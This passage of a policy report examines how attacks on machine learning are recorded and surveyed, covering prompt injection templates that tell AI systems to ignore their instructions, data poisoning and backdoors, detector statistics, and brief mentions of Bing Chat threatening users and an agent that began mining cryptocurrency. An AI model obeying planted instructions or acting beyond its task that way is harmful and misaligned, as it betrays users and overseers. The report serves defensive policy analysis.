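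The Irish assessment covers the use of AI by public bodies. It does not name a single attack on an Irish AI system. The agency instead uses ten case studies from elsewhere, which fall into four groups:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Someone manipulated a model, or showed how to | Tay, Bing Chat, EchoLeak |
| Ordinary software had a flaw or contained malware | Langflow, the AI framework Ray, software packages planted by North Korea's Lazarus Group |
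| AI failed or misbehaved without an attacker | Tessa, Zillow's house-price model, an agent that started mining cryptocurrency |
| Researchers found political bias | The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 |

Of the three cases in the first row, only Tay involved people who meant to do harm. The agency also describes five hypothetical attacks or failures, including a fraud against a tax system and contaminated water that goes undetected. In four of them, the attacker starts with a software flaw, a break-in or an employee's access. The scenarios therefore support access controls more than defences against calculated evasion.

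The agency surveyed public bodies too, but only 12 of the 77 people it contacted replied. It asked how worried they were about a single list of risks that included model poisoning, prompt injection and phishing written by AI. The published results do not show whether anyone had experienced an attack.

### Why attacks may not be recorded

An attack enters the official record only if the victim notices it, tells someone and identifies the cause. NCSC-IE found that few of the organisations it surveyed had any monitoring specific to AI. An ordinary security log might show that an assistant opened a file and contacted a website, both of which it may do every day. To identify a prompt injection, investigators would also need a record of the text that the assistant read beforehand.

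A victim who notices an attack may have no duty to report it. Most reporting laws apply only when there is serious harm or disruption. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. If a company discovers poisoned data before training a model, there may be no leak, interruption or injured customer. The company also has reasons to stay silent, since publicity could put off customers and encourage other attackers.

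An attack on a machine learning system may also be recorded in the wrong category. If a hidden instruction made a hospital's AI assistant send out patient records, the hospital would have to report a personal data breach under European privacy law. The regulator would count it with breaches caused by stolen laptops and misaddressed letters unless somebody recorded the prompt injection separately.

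Official counts can be almost meaningless because many attacks are never noticed, reported or identified as attacks on a model. Suppose attackers succeed against 1,000 organisations in one country. If 100 notice, 20 of those report it and five of the 20 identify an attack on a model, the official count is five. A country with ten successful attacks and better monitoring could also record five. The real proportions are unknown. As with dormant backdoors, a low count is weak evidence of safety but not a sign of hidden attacks.

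In October 2024, MITRE launched a scheme for sharing anonymised incident reports, to make companies less reluctant to report attacks. Anonymity can ease their fear of publicity, but the scheme relies on voluntary reports, so it misses attacks that victims don't notice.

### American proposals for compulsory reporting

In 2026 members of Congress proposed requiring the Defense Department and its suppliers to report AI incidents. The broadest proposal, section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create one programme for the whole department, covering AI from development to use in the field.

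The draft defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. Near misses count if they could have caused significant harm. A "vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could materially affect a mission, compromise a system, create a safety risk or cause unintended behaviour. The draft does not mention poisoning, but poisoned data would count if it had, or could have, one of these effects.

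To address the reluctance to report, the draft would let soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors report in good faith and would bar the department from punishing them for the report alone. After the most serious reports, which need a response across the department, the system could stay in use only once officials had confirmed that any planned fixes were in place.

From 2027 to 2031 the department would have to tell Congress each year how many reports it had received. Officials would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. If an enemy's camouflage fooled one drone's image classifier and a faulty update confused another's, both could appear as programme-level incidents. Congress would therefore learn how often AI caused problems, but not necessarily how often someone had attacked it. Adding a "suspected attack" category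 would take little effort and make the figures much more useful.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, is more specific. It would apply to companies that supply the department with "frontier" models, meaning large models that the Secretary of Defense designates as important to national security. They would have 72 hours after discovery to report theft of a model's weights, attempts by foreign adversaries to get access, supply chain compromises, and poisoning or unauthorised alteration of data. The poisoning category covers training data, the documents a model searches when it answers, and saved copies of the model. Companies would have seven days to report a newly discovered backdoor or other material vulnerability.

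The two proposals would treat the same events differently:

| Event | Draft section 1501 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier finds poisoned training data | Reportable if it could materially affect the system | Reportable within 72 hours |
| Camouflage fools an image classifier | Reportable if it causes harm or seriously reduces performance | Not named, though the underlying weakness might be reportable |
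| A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak a file | Reportable as a security harm | Not named, but probably reportable as an exploit |
| A faulty update makes a model unreliable | Reportable if the effect is serious | Usually not reportable |

S. 4656 would therefore produce better information about poisoning, but it could also produce many trivial reports. The bill sets no minimum harm for poisoned data, so read literally, it would require a supplier that found a few pictures altered with Nightshade in its training set to tell the Pentagon within three days. It instructs the department to issue guidance on which incidents are material or reportable, and whether the reports were manageable would depend on that guidance. The department would have to notify two congressional committees of each incident within seven days, but the reporting section does not require a public count.

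In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed another bill, for companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would have similar deadlines of 72 hours and seven days. Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they gave the department is still accurate. The threshold would spare smaller suppliers the paperwork, but they could also sell the department a poisoned model.

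None of these proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the section 1501 programme the first of its kind but said many details were vague. On 14 July, the Senate failed to open debate on its version of the defence bill. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. MeriTalk reports that the House bill included the programme.

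The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House's approval in July does not guarantee that the compromise includes the reporting programme. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also dated 8 December, does include a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. These tools might help the department find exposed data, but they would not replace a duty to report attacks.

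## Surveys of practitioners and organisations

Anonymous surveys can pick up attacks that victims never reported to the authorities, but their results differ widely. In a 2022 survey of people who work with machine learning, 3.6% described an attack on a model. Two years later, a security company reported that 77% of companies had found breaches of their AI. The gap probably comes mostly from what each survey counted and who answered it.

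### What practitioners had experienced

The American commission cited the 2020 Microsoft interviews, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to protect their models. This figure measures only preparation, and an organisation without such tools may never have been attacked.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on machine learning. They recruited first from their own contacts and then by messaging members of online machine learning communities, and they did not pay participants. A few people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their work. Those who answered were therefore probably more interested in these attacks than the average practitioner.

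The researchers asked respondents, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" They then asked the 24 people (17.3%) who said yes to describe the worst case.

| What they described | People | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
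| Something too vague to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Only the first two rows list attacks on machine learning, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion reports were about self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five descriptions mentions a backdoor or calculated changes to an input.

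The 3.6% could also be too low. Because people described only their worst case, someone who reported a serious data breach could have left out a smaller attack on a model. If all nine vague answers referred to attacks on models, the share would be 10%. In answer to a later question, one participant described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and shared what they found, which is the crude form that evasion usually takes.

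Five cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the researchers had chosen the 139 people at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. The question didn't specify a time period, so the answers don't give a yearly rate.

Grosse and colleagues also checked how reliable participants' stated concerns were by including an invented attack among the real ones. In this attack, a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it.

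### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could see or do with their systems. The researchers recruited them in 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and 201 completed the whole questionnaire. The paper compares their answers with the threat models in published papers on six kinds of attack.

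All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but the papers were often "too generous with the attacker". Many assumed the attacker had access that few companies allow.

| Access open to outsiders | Attack it makes possible | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |
| Training data, and the ability to submit inputs | Backdoor with a trigger | 4.7% |
| The model's parameters, and the ability to submit inputs | White-box evasion | 4.1% |
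| The ability to submit inputs and see outputs, without the parameters | Black-box evasion | 34.6% |

Whether an attack is feasible also depends on how many queries an outsider can make. About 37% of participants allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries could try the attack on only about a quarter of the systems, even if those systems had no other defences.

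The researchers made a similar criticism of poisoning research. They compared 16 poisoning papers with practice and found that 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but at most 11% of participants took that much of their data from public sources. This criticism applies less to the later experiments on language models, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The survey also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

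Some participants may have been more exposed than they thought. About four in ten of those who said that outsiders could not access their training data took at least 1% of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it before the company collected it. Nearly half of all participants adapted models trained by someone else, and those models could already contain a backdoor.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the words "where appropriate" in Article 15 of the AI Act are crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. They also repeated their earlier question about circumventions but did not publish how many people said yes.

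### Why practitioners do not use defences

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies rarely defend their models. They wanted a varied group rather than a representative one. They recruited most of the participants on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and offered $89 for a 90-minute interview. The advertisement did not mention security, so it would not have attracted people with a special interest in the subject.

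Nearly half of the interviewees had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. None monitored their models for attacks. Company training typically covered passwords and phishing, and their security colleagues worked separately from them. Several assumed that protecting the model was someone else's job.

Some interviewees had also misunderstood the attacks. One, whose company let customers use its models over the internet, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. In fact, a black-box attacker needs only the access that customers already have.

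Another interviewee said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, because mistakes cost it money. Others said they had no time to learn about defences or add them.

Mink and colleagues treat all of these as barriers to overcome. That makes sense for the misunderstandings, but a bank that refuses to give up accuracy may be making the right decision. Raff and colleagues' calculation showed that a robust model can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. But companies that don't look for attacks have little basis for judging how rare they are.

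*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds little on this point. Its industry survey had 12 respondents, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cyber security and a university's alumni network. The academic participants were 15 students who tried two hacking exercises and answered questions mainly about them. Because the two groups answered different questions, the paper can't show whether industry and academia disagree about the threat.

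Five of the 12 professionals said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, including poor protection of private data. This does not mean they had seen attacks. Those with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. People who knew about these attacks also worried about them more in the 2022 survey. They may understand the danger better, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

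### The British business survey

The UK government used DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), which covered 350 businesses, as evidence in its 2024 consultation. Interviewers telephoned 10,924 businesses in sectors such as manufacturing, finance and health, and asked for the person responsible for cyber security. Only 3% of the businesses took part, partly because interviewers could not reach many of them and others had no plans to use AI. DSIT oversampled large and medium-sized companies and warned that the results do not represent British business as a whole.

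Of the 239 businesses that already used AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it, and another 13% were unsure whether they had any. By comparison, 72% of all participants had a formal policy on general cyber security risks.

The 47% is hard to interpret because the businesses used AI in very different ways. The most common product was ChatGPT, which 38% of the AI users mentioned. A company that only drafts letters with ChatGPT can't inspect the training data or remove a backdoor, so having no special practices may mean only that it has no rule about what staff can paste into the chatbot. The same answer is more worrying from a company that trains its own model to approve payments.

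The survey also asked whether businesses expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products. About 39% said no and 33% were unsure, which suggests that most buyers were not yet asking for the kind of security baseline DSIT proposed.

DSIT surveyed businesses to learn how they used AI, how they protected it and what they planned to do. Its stated aims did not include measuring how many had suffered an attack, so the survey is evidence only about preparation.

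### How a survey gets to 77%

*Survey of security leaders shows AI adoption is accelerating* (2024) reports on a survey of 150 leaders in IT security and data science by HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models. HiddenLayer reported that 77% of companies had identified breaches to their AI in the past year, but that only 14% of IT leaders said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks.

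Chance alone can't explain the difference from the 2022 survey. If HiddenLayer had picked its 150 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

The definition of a breach is a more likely explanation. Anvilogic's *2025 AI Risk Report*, which summarises a later HiddenLayer report, says that companies traced 45% of reported breaches to malware from public repositories. Such malware is usually an ordinary software attack, like the harmful files found on Hugging Face.

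Another survey counts attacks carried out with AI, whatever their target. CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks* describes this 2026 poll by the company Databarracks, in which 25% of 500 British IT decision-makers had experienced an "AI-driven" attack.

A hypothetical example shows how much a survey's question matters. A lender uses a machine learning model to score loan applications. In one year, an employee downloads a free model containing malware, another pastes customer records into a public chatbot, and a fraudster phones the accounts department with an AI copy of the director's voice. Nobody deceives the scoring model or tampers with its training data.

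| What a survey might count | The lender's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the company's AI | Yes | The model file contained malware |
| Privacy breaches or security incidents involving AI | Yes | Customer records went into a chatbot |
| AI-driven cyber attacks | Yes | The fraudster used AI to copy a voice |
| Attacks through an AI application's prompt | No | Nobody sent hostile text to the lender's own AI |
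| Evasion or poisoning of a model | No | The scoring model and its data were untouched |

If every surveyed company were like this one, the reported rate would be 100% or 0%, depending on the question. The question also affects the rate in real surveys, though less starkly. VentureBeat reports an older survey by the research company Gartner in which 41% of organisations had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by insiders and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, only about 11% of all organisations had such an attack, and some of those attacks may have been on ordinary servers.

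Who answers a survey can also distort the rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 companies have suffered an attack. If 9% of those companies answer but only 3% of the others do, 45 of the 330 respondents will report an attack, a rate of about 14% when the true rate is 5%. Victims may also prefer not to talk about an attack, which would bias the rate downwards.

According to VentureBeat, the remaining companies in HiddenLayer's survey were unsure whether anyone had attacked their models. If that is right, no company in the survey was confident that it had avoided attack. That would be strange for a cross-section of businesses, and it is another reason not to apply the 77% figure to companies in general.

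HiddenLayer also benefits if customers believe that attacks are common and that few companies are ready for them. Its figures may still be honest, since a broad question can produce a high number. Grosse and colleagues study these attacks professionally, so they too had some reason to want a high figure. But their result is easier to trust because they asked people what had happened and published a breakdown that made the problem look smaller.

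### More recent surveys

Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cyber security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between March and May 2025. In the previous 12 months, 32% had experienced an attack on an AI application that used the application's prompt. This question was the narrowest among recent surveys and, unlike the 2022 question, specified a time period and a method of attack.

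The 32% figure suggests that attempts to manipulate chatbots were common by 2025, but it could include very minor ones. It might cover both a customer talking a shop's chatbot into insulting a rival and a thief using a hidden instruction to steal files. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks succeeded or caused a loss.

For its 2026 report, HiddenLayer surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and attributed more than one in eight reported AI breaches to autonomous agents. This is a share of breaches, so it doesn't show how likely a company is to suffer such a breach. In these breaches, an agent might have been the target of an attack, the means of carrying it out or the cause of an accident.

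None of these surveys combines a demonstrably representative sample with a question limited to attacks on models. A better survey would select organisations at random from those that run their own AI systems and cover a fixed period. It would count attempts separately from successes and collect a short description of each case so that researchers could exclude cases of malware and voice cloning.

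### Attacks that respondents did not notice

Even a well-designed survey can count only attacks that someone noticed. In their 2024 survey, Grosse and colleagues tried to measure how many might go unseen by asking practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve centred on 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

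Surveys could reduce this problem by asking what monitoring each organisation has and publishing a separate attack rate for those that would probably notice an attack.

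## Whether few recorded attacks are a reason to wait

Few recorded attacks are a good reason to delay expensive rules, but not to delay rules that would reveal whether attacks are happening. Both sides in a recent dispute over AI policy and evidence roughly agree on this. They disagree about how much a lack of recorded attacks proves and who should have to prove what.

### What a clean search proves

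Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has never occurred. According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), if a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence, as long as n is more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can therefore rule out a risk of 5%, but not one of 2%.

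If each operation has a risk p, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, which is where the 3 comes from. If the risk were higher, a clean record would be very surprising.

A search for backdoors needs one more number, because detectors miss some of them. Let p be the share of models that have a backdoor and s the share of backdoors that the detector catches. Each randomly chosen model then has a probability of p × s of producing a find, and the upper limit becomes

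p ≈ 3 / (n × s).

If inspectors check 1,000 random models with a detector that catches half of all backdoors, and they find none, the 95% upper limit on the share of models with backdoors is about 3 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%.

This is the highest plausible figure, not the best estimate. Two common statistical methods for expressing complete ignorance about a rate before seeing any data give estimates of about 0.2% and 0.1% from the same search. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in later calculations, out of caution, may lead to worse decisions. Here, a government that did so would overstate the expected harm by a factor of three to six. The paper recommends using whatever else is known, such as how attractive the attack is compared with the alternatives.

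The limit also depends heavily on s:

| Share of backdoors the detector catches | Upper limit after 1,000 clean checks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.2% | None |

Researchers can measure s, the share of backdoors a detector catches, only on backdoors they know about, usually ones they planted themselves, and a real attacker may choose a different kind. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors triggered by a small patch, but none triggered by a topic. If it finds nothing in 1,000 models, that puts an upper limit of 0.33% on the share of models with the first kind of backdoor, but no limit on the share with the second.

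The inspectors' judgement affects s too. Because ordinary training can produce weaknesses that look like backdoors, an inspector may dismiss a deliberate backdoor as an accident. If the detector flags 80% of backdoors and inspectors recognise half of those as deliberate, s is 40%.

The calculation also fails if the sample isn't random. Suppose a website hosts a million models and inspectors check the 1,000 most popular. A doctored model uploaded under a misspelled name, as in the PoisonGPT exercise, will probably not be among them. Even if 50,000 of the other models had backdoors, the inspectors would find none of them.

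Related models cause a similar problem. If the 1,000 models are all adaptations of 50 original ones, and attackers plant backdoors only in the originals, the inspectors have made only about 50 independent checks. With s at 50%, the limit rises from 0.6% to about 12%.

Outsiders can't use TrojAI's search of public repositories to calculate an upper limit on the share of models with backdoors, because Reese and colleagues give neither the number of models searched nor the detection rate. A limit of one model in 10,000 would require checking 60,000 models without finding a backdoor, using a detector that catches half of all backdoors. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, someone would have to investigate about 3,000 false alarms.

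### Two threats that took different paths

Even a perfect search would find only past attacks. Unlike surgical complications, attacks can change quickly in response to precautions, because attackers choose their methods.

Researchers publicly demonstrated prompt injection in 2022. By 2026 it was on thousands of web pages, and an attacker had used it to steal cryptocurrency. Copying helped it spread, and anyone who can edit a web page can paste in an existing injection. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their collection. The most common, which told AI systems to ignore their instructions and return random numbers, appeared on 373 hosts.

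A lack of recorded prompt injection attacks in 2022 would have been weak evidence that the risk would stay low, because few people were using language models to read web pages or handle email. Attacks followed after these uses became more common.

Researchers have worried about altered road signs since 2017, but there appears to be no public record of anyone altering a sign to fool a self-driving car outside a test. Research continues. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, recommends a recent academic review of such attacks. The review includes an example in which a flashlight makes a car read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h.

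The closest real case occurred in Denver in 2026, where a man repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling his car in front of them. He then boxed them in with traffic cones and threw eggs at them (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports more than 30 incidents. Waymo estimated its total cost at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office did not press charges because it saw no damage.

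The cars recognised the cones correctly and treated the area as closed, as their makers intended, so this was not evasion. But the incident suggests why nobody seems to bother with calculated stickers. Someone who wants to stop a driverless car can use equipment from a hardware shop, and someone who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign.

| | Prompt injection | Altered road signs |
|---|---|---|
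| First public demonstration | 2022 | 2017 |
| Recorded use by late 2026 | Thousands of web pages and at least one large theft | No known case |
| What the attacker can gain | Money, data or publicity for a product | Disruption or injury, rarely money |
| What it takes to repeat | Copying a sentence | Visiting another sign |
| Simpler alternatives | Few, if the target is an AI assistant | Cones, or removing the sign |

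The same arithmetic works for periods of time. Nine years without an attack on road signs would give an upper limit of 3/9, or about one attack every three years. But this assumes someone would have noticed every attack and the number of possible targets stayed the same. A car that misreads a sign and hits nothing may never appear in a police report. Driverless taxis are also still spreading to new cities, and Waymo's service in Denver started only in September 2026.

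Waiting has therefore done no visible harm in the case of road signs, but a government that waited for real cases of prompt injection had less than four years to prepare between the first demonstrations and a six-figure theft. In both cases, what attackers stood to gain, how much effort the attack took and what alternatives they had would have been a better guide than the number of past attacks, though these factors would not have predicted when an attack would happen.

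### Claims that nobody can refute

Sceptics argue that warnings about security are too easy to make. Herley points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack might still come later. For the same reason, nobody can disprove a claim that a system will be attacked unless the claim includes a deadline.

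Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. An expert who calls the password unsafe can always reply that no thief has tried yet.

As a result, a new attack, or even speculation about one, can justify adding a security measure, but no evidence can justify removing one. Nobody can rank the measures either, because each depends on different assumptions about attackers. This fits the British risk assessment, which deliberately does not rank the vulnerabilities it identifies.

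Requirements can pile up until nobody can meet them all. For example, experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that for 100 accounts this means remembering 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley also explains why a measure with no visible benefit may still be useful. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to watch millions of people for several years to see whether a defence helps. Attackers may also have ignored a weakness only because they had an easier way in, and might start exploiting the weakness when that way is closed.

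His remedy is to say in advance when a measure should make a difference. Supporters of the record-keeping provision in Britain's code could predict that, when someone reports a poisoned website, developers with records of their training data will establish much faster than other developers whether they used it. If several such reports came in and the records made no difference, the government would have a reason to drop the provision, but it could not test a rule that merely said "developers should guard against poisoning" in this way.

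This is a strong argument against permanent requirements that nobody reviews, but a weaker one against a temporary measure with a stated purpose or against paying for research. It also doesn't favour people who say an attack will never happen, because they can't point to evidence either.

### Worst cases and precaution

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to planning around the most frightening possibility. He argues that people who plan this way consider only half of the costs and benefits, since they ignore what people lose by avoiding the danger. He adds that they demand proof that the worst case is impossible and treat ignorance as a reason to act.

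His most useful point is that worst cases can support opposite policies. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of electricity and collapse into disorder. Similarly, an attacker might poison a model that reads hospital scans, but a hospital that refuses to use the model might miss cancers.

Schneier puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. That includes a government that introduces a security rule, but also a bank that replaces its loan officers with a model, because the bank is changing how it treats customers. By this standard, the bank should have to show that the model is safe enough to use, including against people who try to fool it.

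Some official documents do rely on worst cases. In one of the Irish cyber security agency's hypothetical scenarios, contaminated water goes undetected. But the AI Act and the draft European standard both let makers consider how likely an attack is. The criticism therefore applies more to the warnings than to most of the rules.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes a related objection from environmental law. In its strong form, the precautionary principle calls for regulating an activity unless its supporters can show that it is safe. Sunstein argues that this gives no direction, because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. The principle would forbid both allowing a new drug that might have side effects and keeping that drug from patients who might die without it.

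Rules against attacks on AI can create risks too. Suppose a hospital's model reads 100,000 scans a year, and training it to resist altered images lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. The model then misreads 1,000 more scans every year, whether or not anyone attacks it.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and often ignore how likely it is. Anyone can picture the crash an altered stop sign could cause, much more easily than they can picture a slightly less accurate classifier.

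However, Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster is often sensible. A milder form of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Sunstein's argument is most damaging to the strong form, which none of the governments described earlier has adopted for these attacks. They have not banned models that might contain a backdoor or demanded proof that a model has none.

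### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other academics called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting rules that commit them heavily to one course. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such standards can lead governments to neglect some risks and give companies an excuse for delay.

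People who argue against waiting cite tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Industries under threat of regulation funded research that cast doubt on the harm their products caused, then argued that scientists still disagreed.

The comparison with tobacco only partly fits attacks on machine learning. Scientists already had considerable evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry disputed it. With backdoors, nobody has shown that companies are hiding a record of real attacks. But companies control much of the relevant evidence, such as the logs that would show whether their AI agents had followed hidden instructions. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

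Their other historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The clean record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. It was also weak evidence of safety, since the 95% upper limit on the risk of disaster was still about 28% per flight. But the warnings were specific, which makes them more like a laboratory demonstration of an attack than a vague fear about the future.

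Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for leaving out five authors' links to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks. Readers should know about such links, but they do not show that the argument is wrong. Bommasani and 19 co-authors listed several of these links in a fuller version published in July 2025.

The 2025 version is closer to the critics' position than the dispute suggests. It acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and says that policymakers should not do nothing while evidence is limited. Casper and colleagues accept in turn that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone some rules.

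Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing enough about a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information.

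The distinction is less clear for security. Article 15(5) of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to take suitable measures against attack. This could act as a ban, even though it sounds like a rule about process, because a system that can't resist the relevant attacks may not be lawful to sell. Casper and colleagues' own security proposal is much milder and would only require developers to document their measures in general terms.

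### Rules that would produce evidence

Both groups want governments to find out more, and several of their proposals overlap:

| Proposal | Bommasani and co-authors, 2025 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for risks | Encourage tests before release, with outside help | Require internal and independent assessments |
| Information from developers | Require more disclosure, especially to the public | Require it, with a redacted version for the public |
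| Harm after release | More monitoring and clearer reporting standards | Require monitoring and incident reports |
| Outside researchers | Protect good-faith research from legal action | Make developers document any such protection |

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. In February 2025 they judged that Britain had met only one, by setting up a government AI institute, while the EU had fully met nine, including incident reporting.

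Requiring developers to record the dangers they find would change their incentives. Lawyers sometimes advise staff not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the record in court. An engineer who finds suspicious files in a training set may therefore tell a manager in person and leave no record. If every developer had to keep records, the careful ones would be at less of a disadvantage.

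Developers may object that the requirements are a burden and could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large companies have already promised to do much of this, though that is less convincing for small companies. They also argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This is sound in principle, but officials can misread figures, for example by counting laboratory tests as attacks.

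A few specific numbers about attacks on machine learning would be more useful than general reports on risk. A government could check a random sample of public models each year and publish the sample size, the detection rate for each kind of backdoor and the number of false alarms. Companies that run AI agents could report how many hidden instructions their agents encountered and how many they followed. Regulators would have to keep some details private, because a list of backdoors that the detector misses would help attackers choose one.

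Bommasani and co-authors also suggest agreeing in advance on what a government will do if certain evidence appears. For example, if hidden instructions succeeded in more than one in 100,000 agent sessions, agents that can spend money might have to ask the user to confirm every payment. People who disagree about whether attacks will succeed that often could still agree on the response.

Such a plan works only if the measurements are frequent enough. The attack on the coding tool Cline came about a week after a researcher published the weakness, so an annual survey could have reported a low rate just before the attack. It is better to adopt precautions that are easy to adopt, such as limits on what an agent can do without permission, before the threshold is reached.

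## What early regulation costs and gains

Expensive rules are harder to time than cheap precautions. A government may pay for protection nobody needs if it imposes the rules too early, but if it waits too long, it has to write them while attackers are already doing damage.

### The arithmetic of timing

Suppose an early rule costs €10 million. Waiting costs nothing if attacks stay rare. If they become common, the government must then regulate late, which costs €25 million, and attackers cause €15 million in losses in the meantime. If p is the probability that attacks become common, waiting costs €40 million × p on average, so the early rule is cheaper if p is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

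This calculation assumes that the early rule prevents all the losses. If it prevents only half, acting early costs 10, plus 7.5 if attacks become common, and the threshold rises to 10 ÷ (40 − 7.5), or about 31%.

The threshold depends more on two other assumptions. If late rules cost no more than early ones, the threshold is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. If the early rule has only an even chance of targeting the right attack, and is useless otherwise, the threshold is 50%.

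Nobody knows p for calculated evasion or backdoors, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. But most arguments about timing are claims about one of the other numbers, and some of those claims can be checked.

### Arguments for acting early

Standards take years to write. The EU's AI security standard was still a draft more than three years after the Commission asked for it. A government that started writing one only after the first serious attack could leave companies without detailed instructions for just as long.

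A government can commission a standard early and keep it voluntary, as Britain did. But an early text may miss the attack that matters most. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year before researchers publicly demonstrated prompt injection, and the Act's list of attacks still does not name it.

Supporters of early rules also argue that adding security later costs more than building it in. Hospital software offers some evidence for this. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that switching to a newer set of disease codes would cost large US health centres up to $20 million each and take up to 15 years. In 2013 most hospitals still used codes from 1978, although a new edition had come out in 1990.

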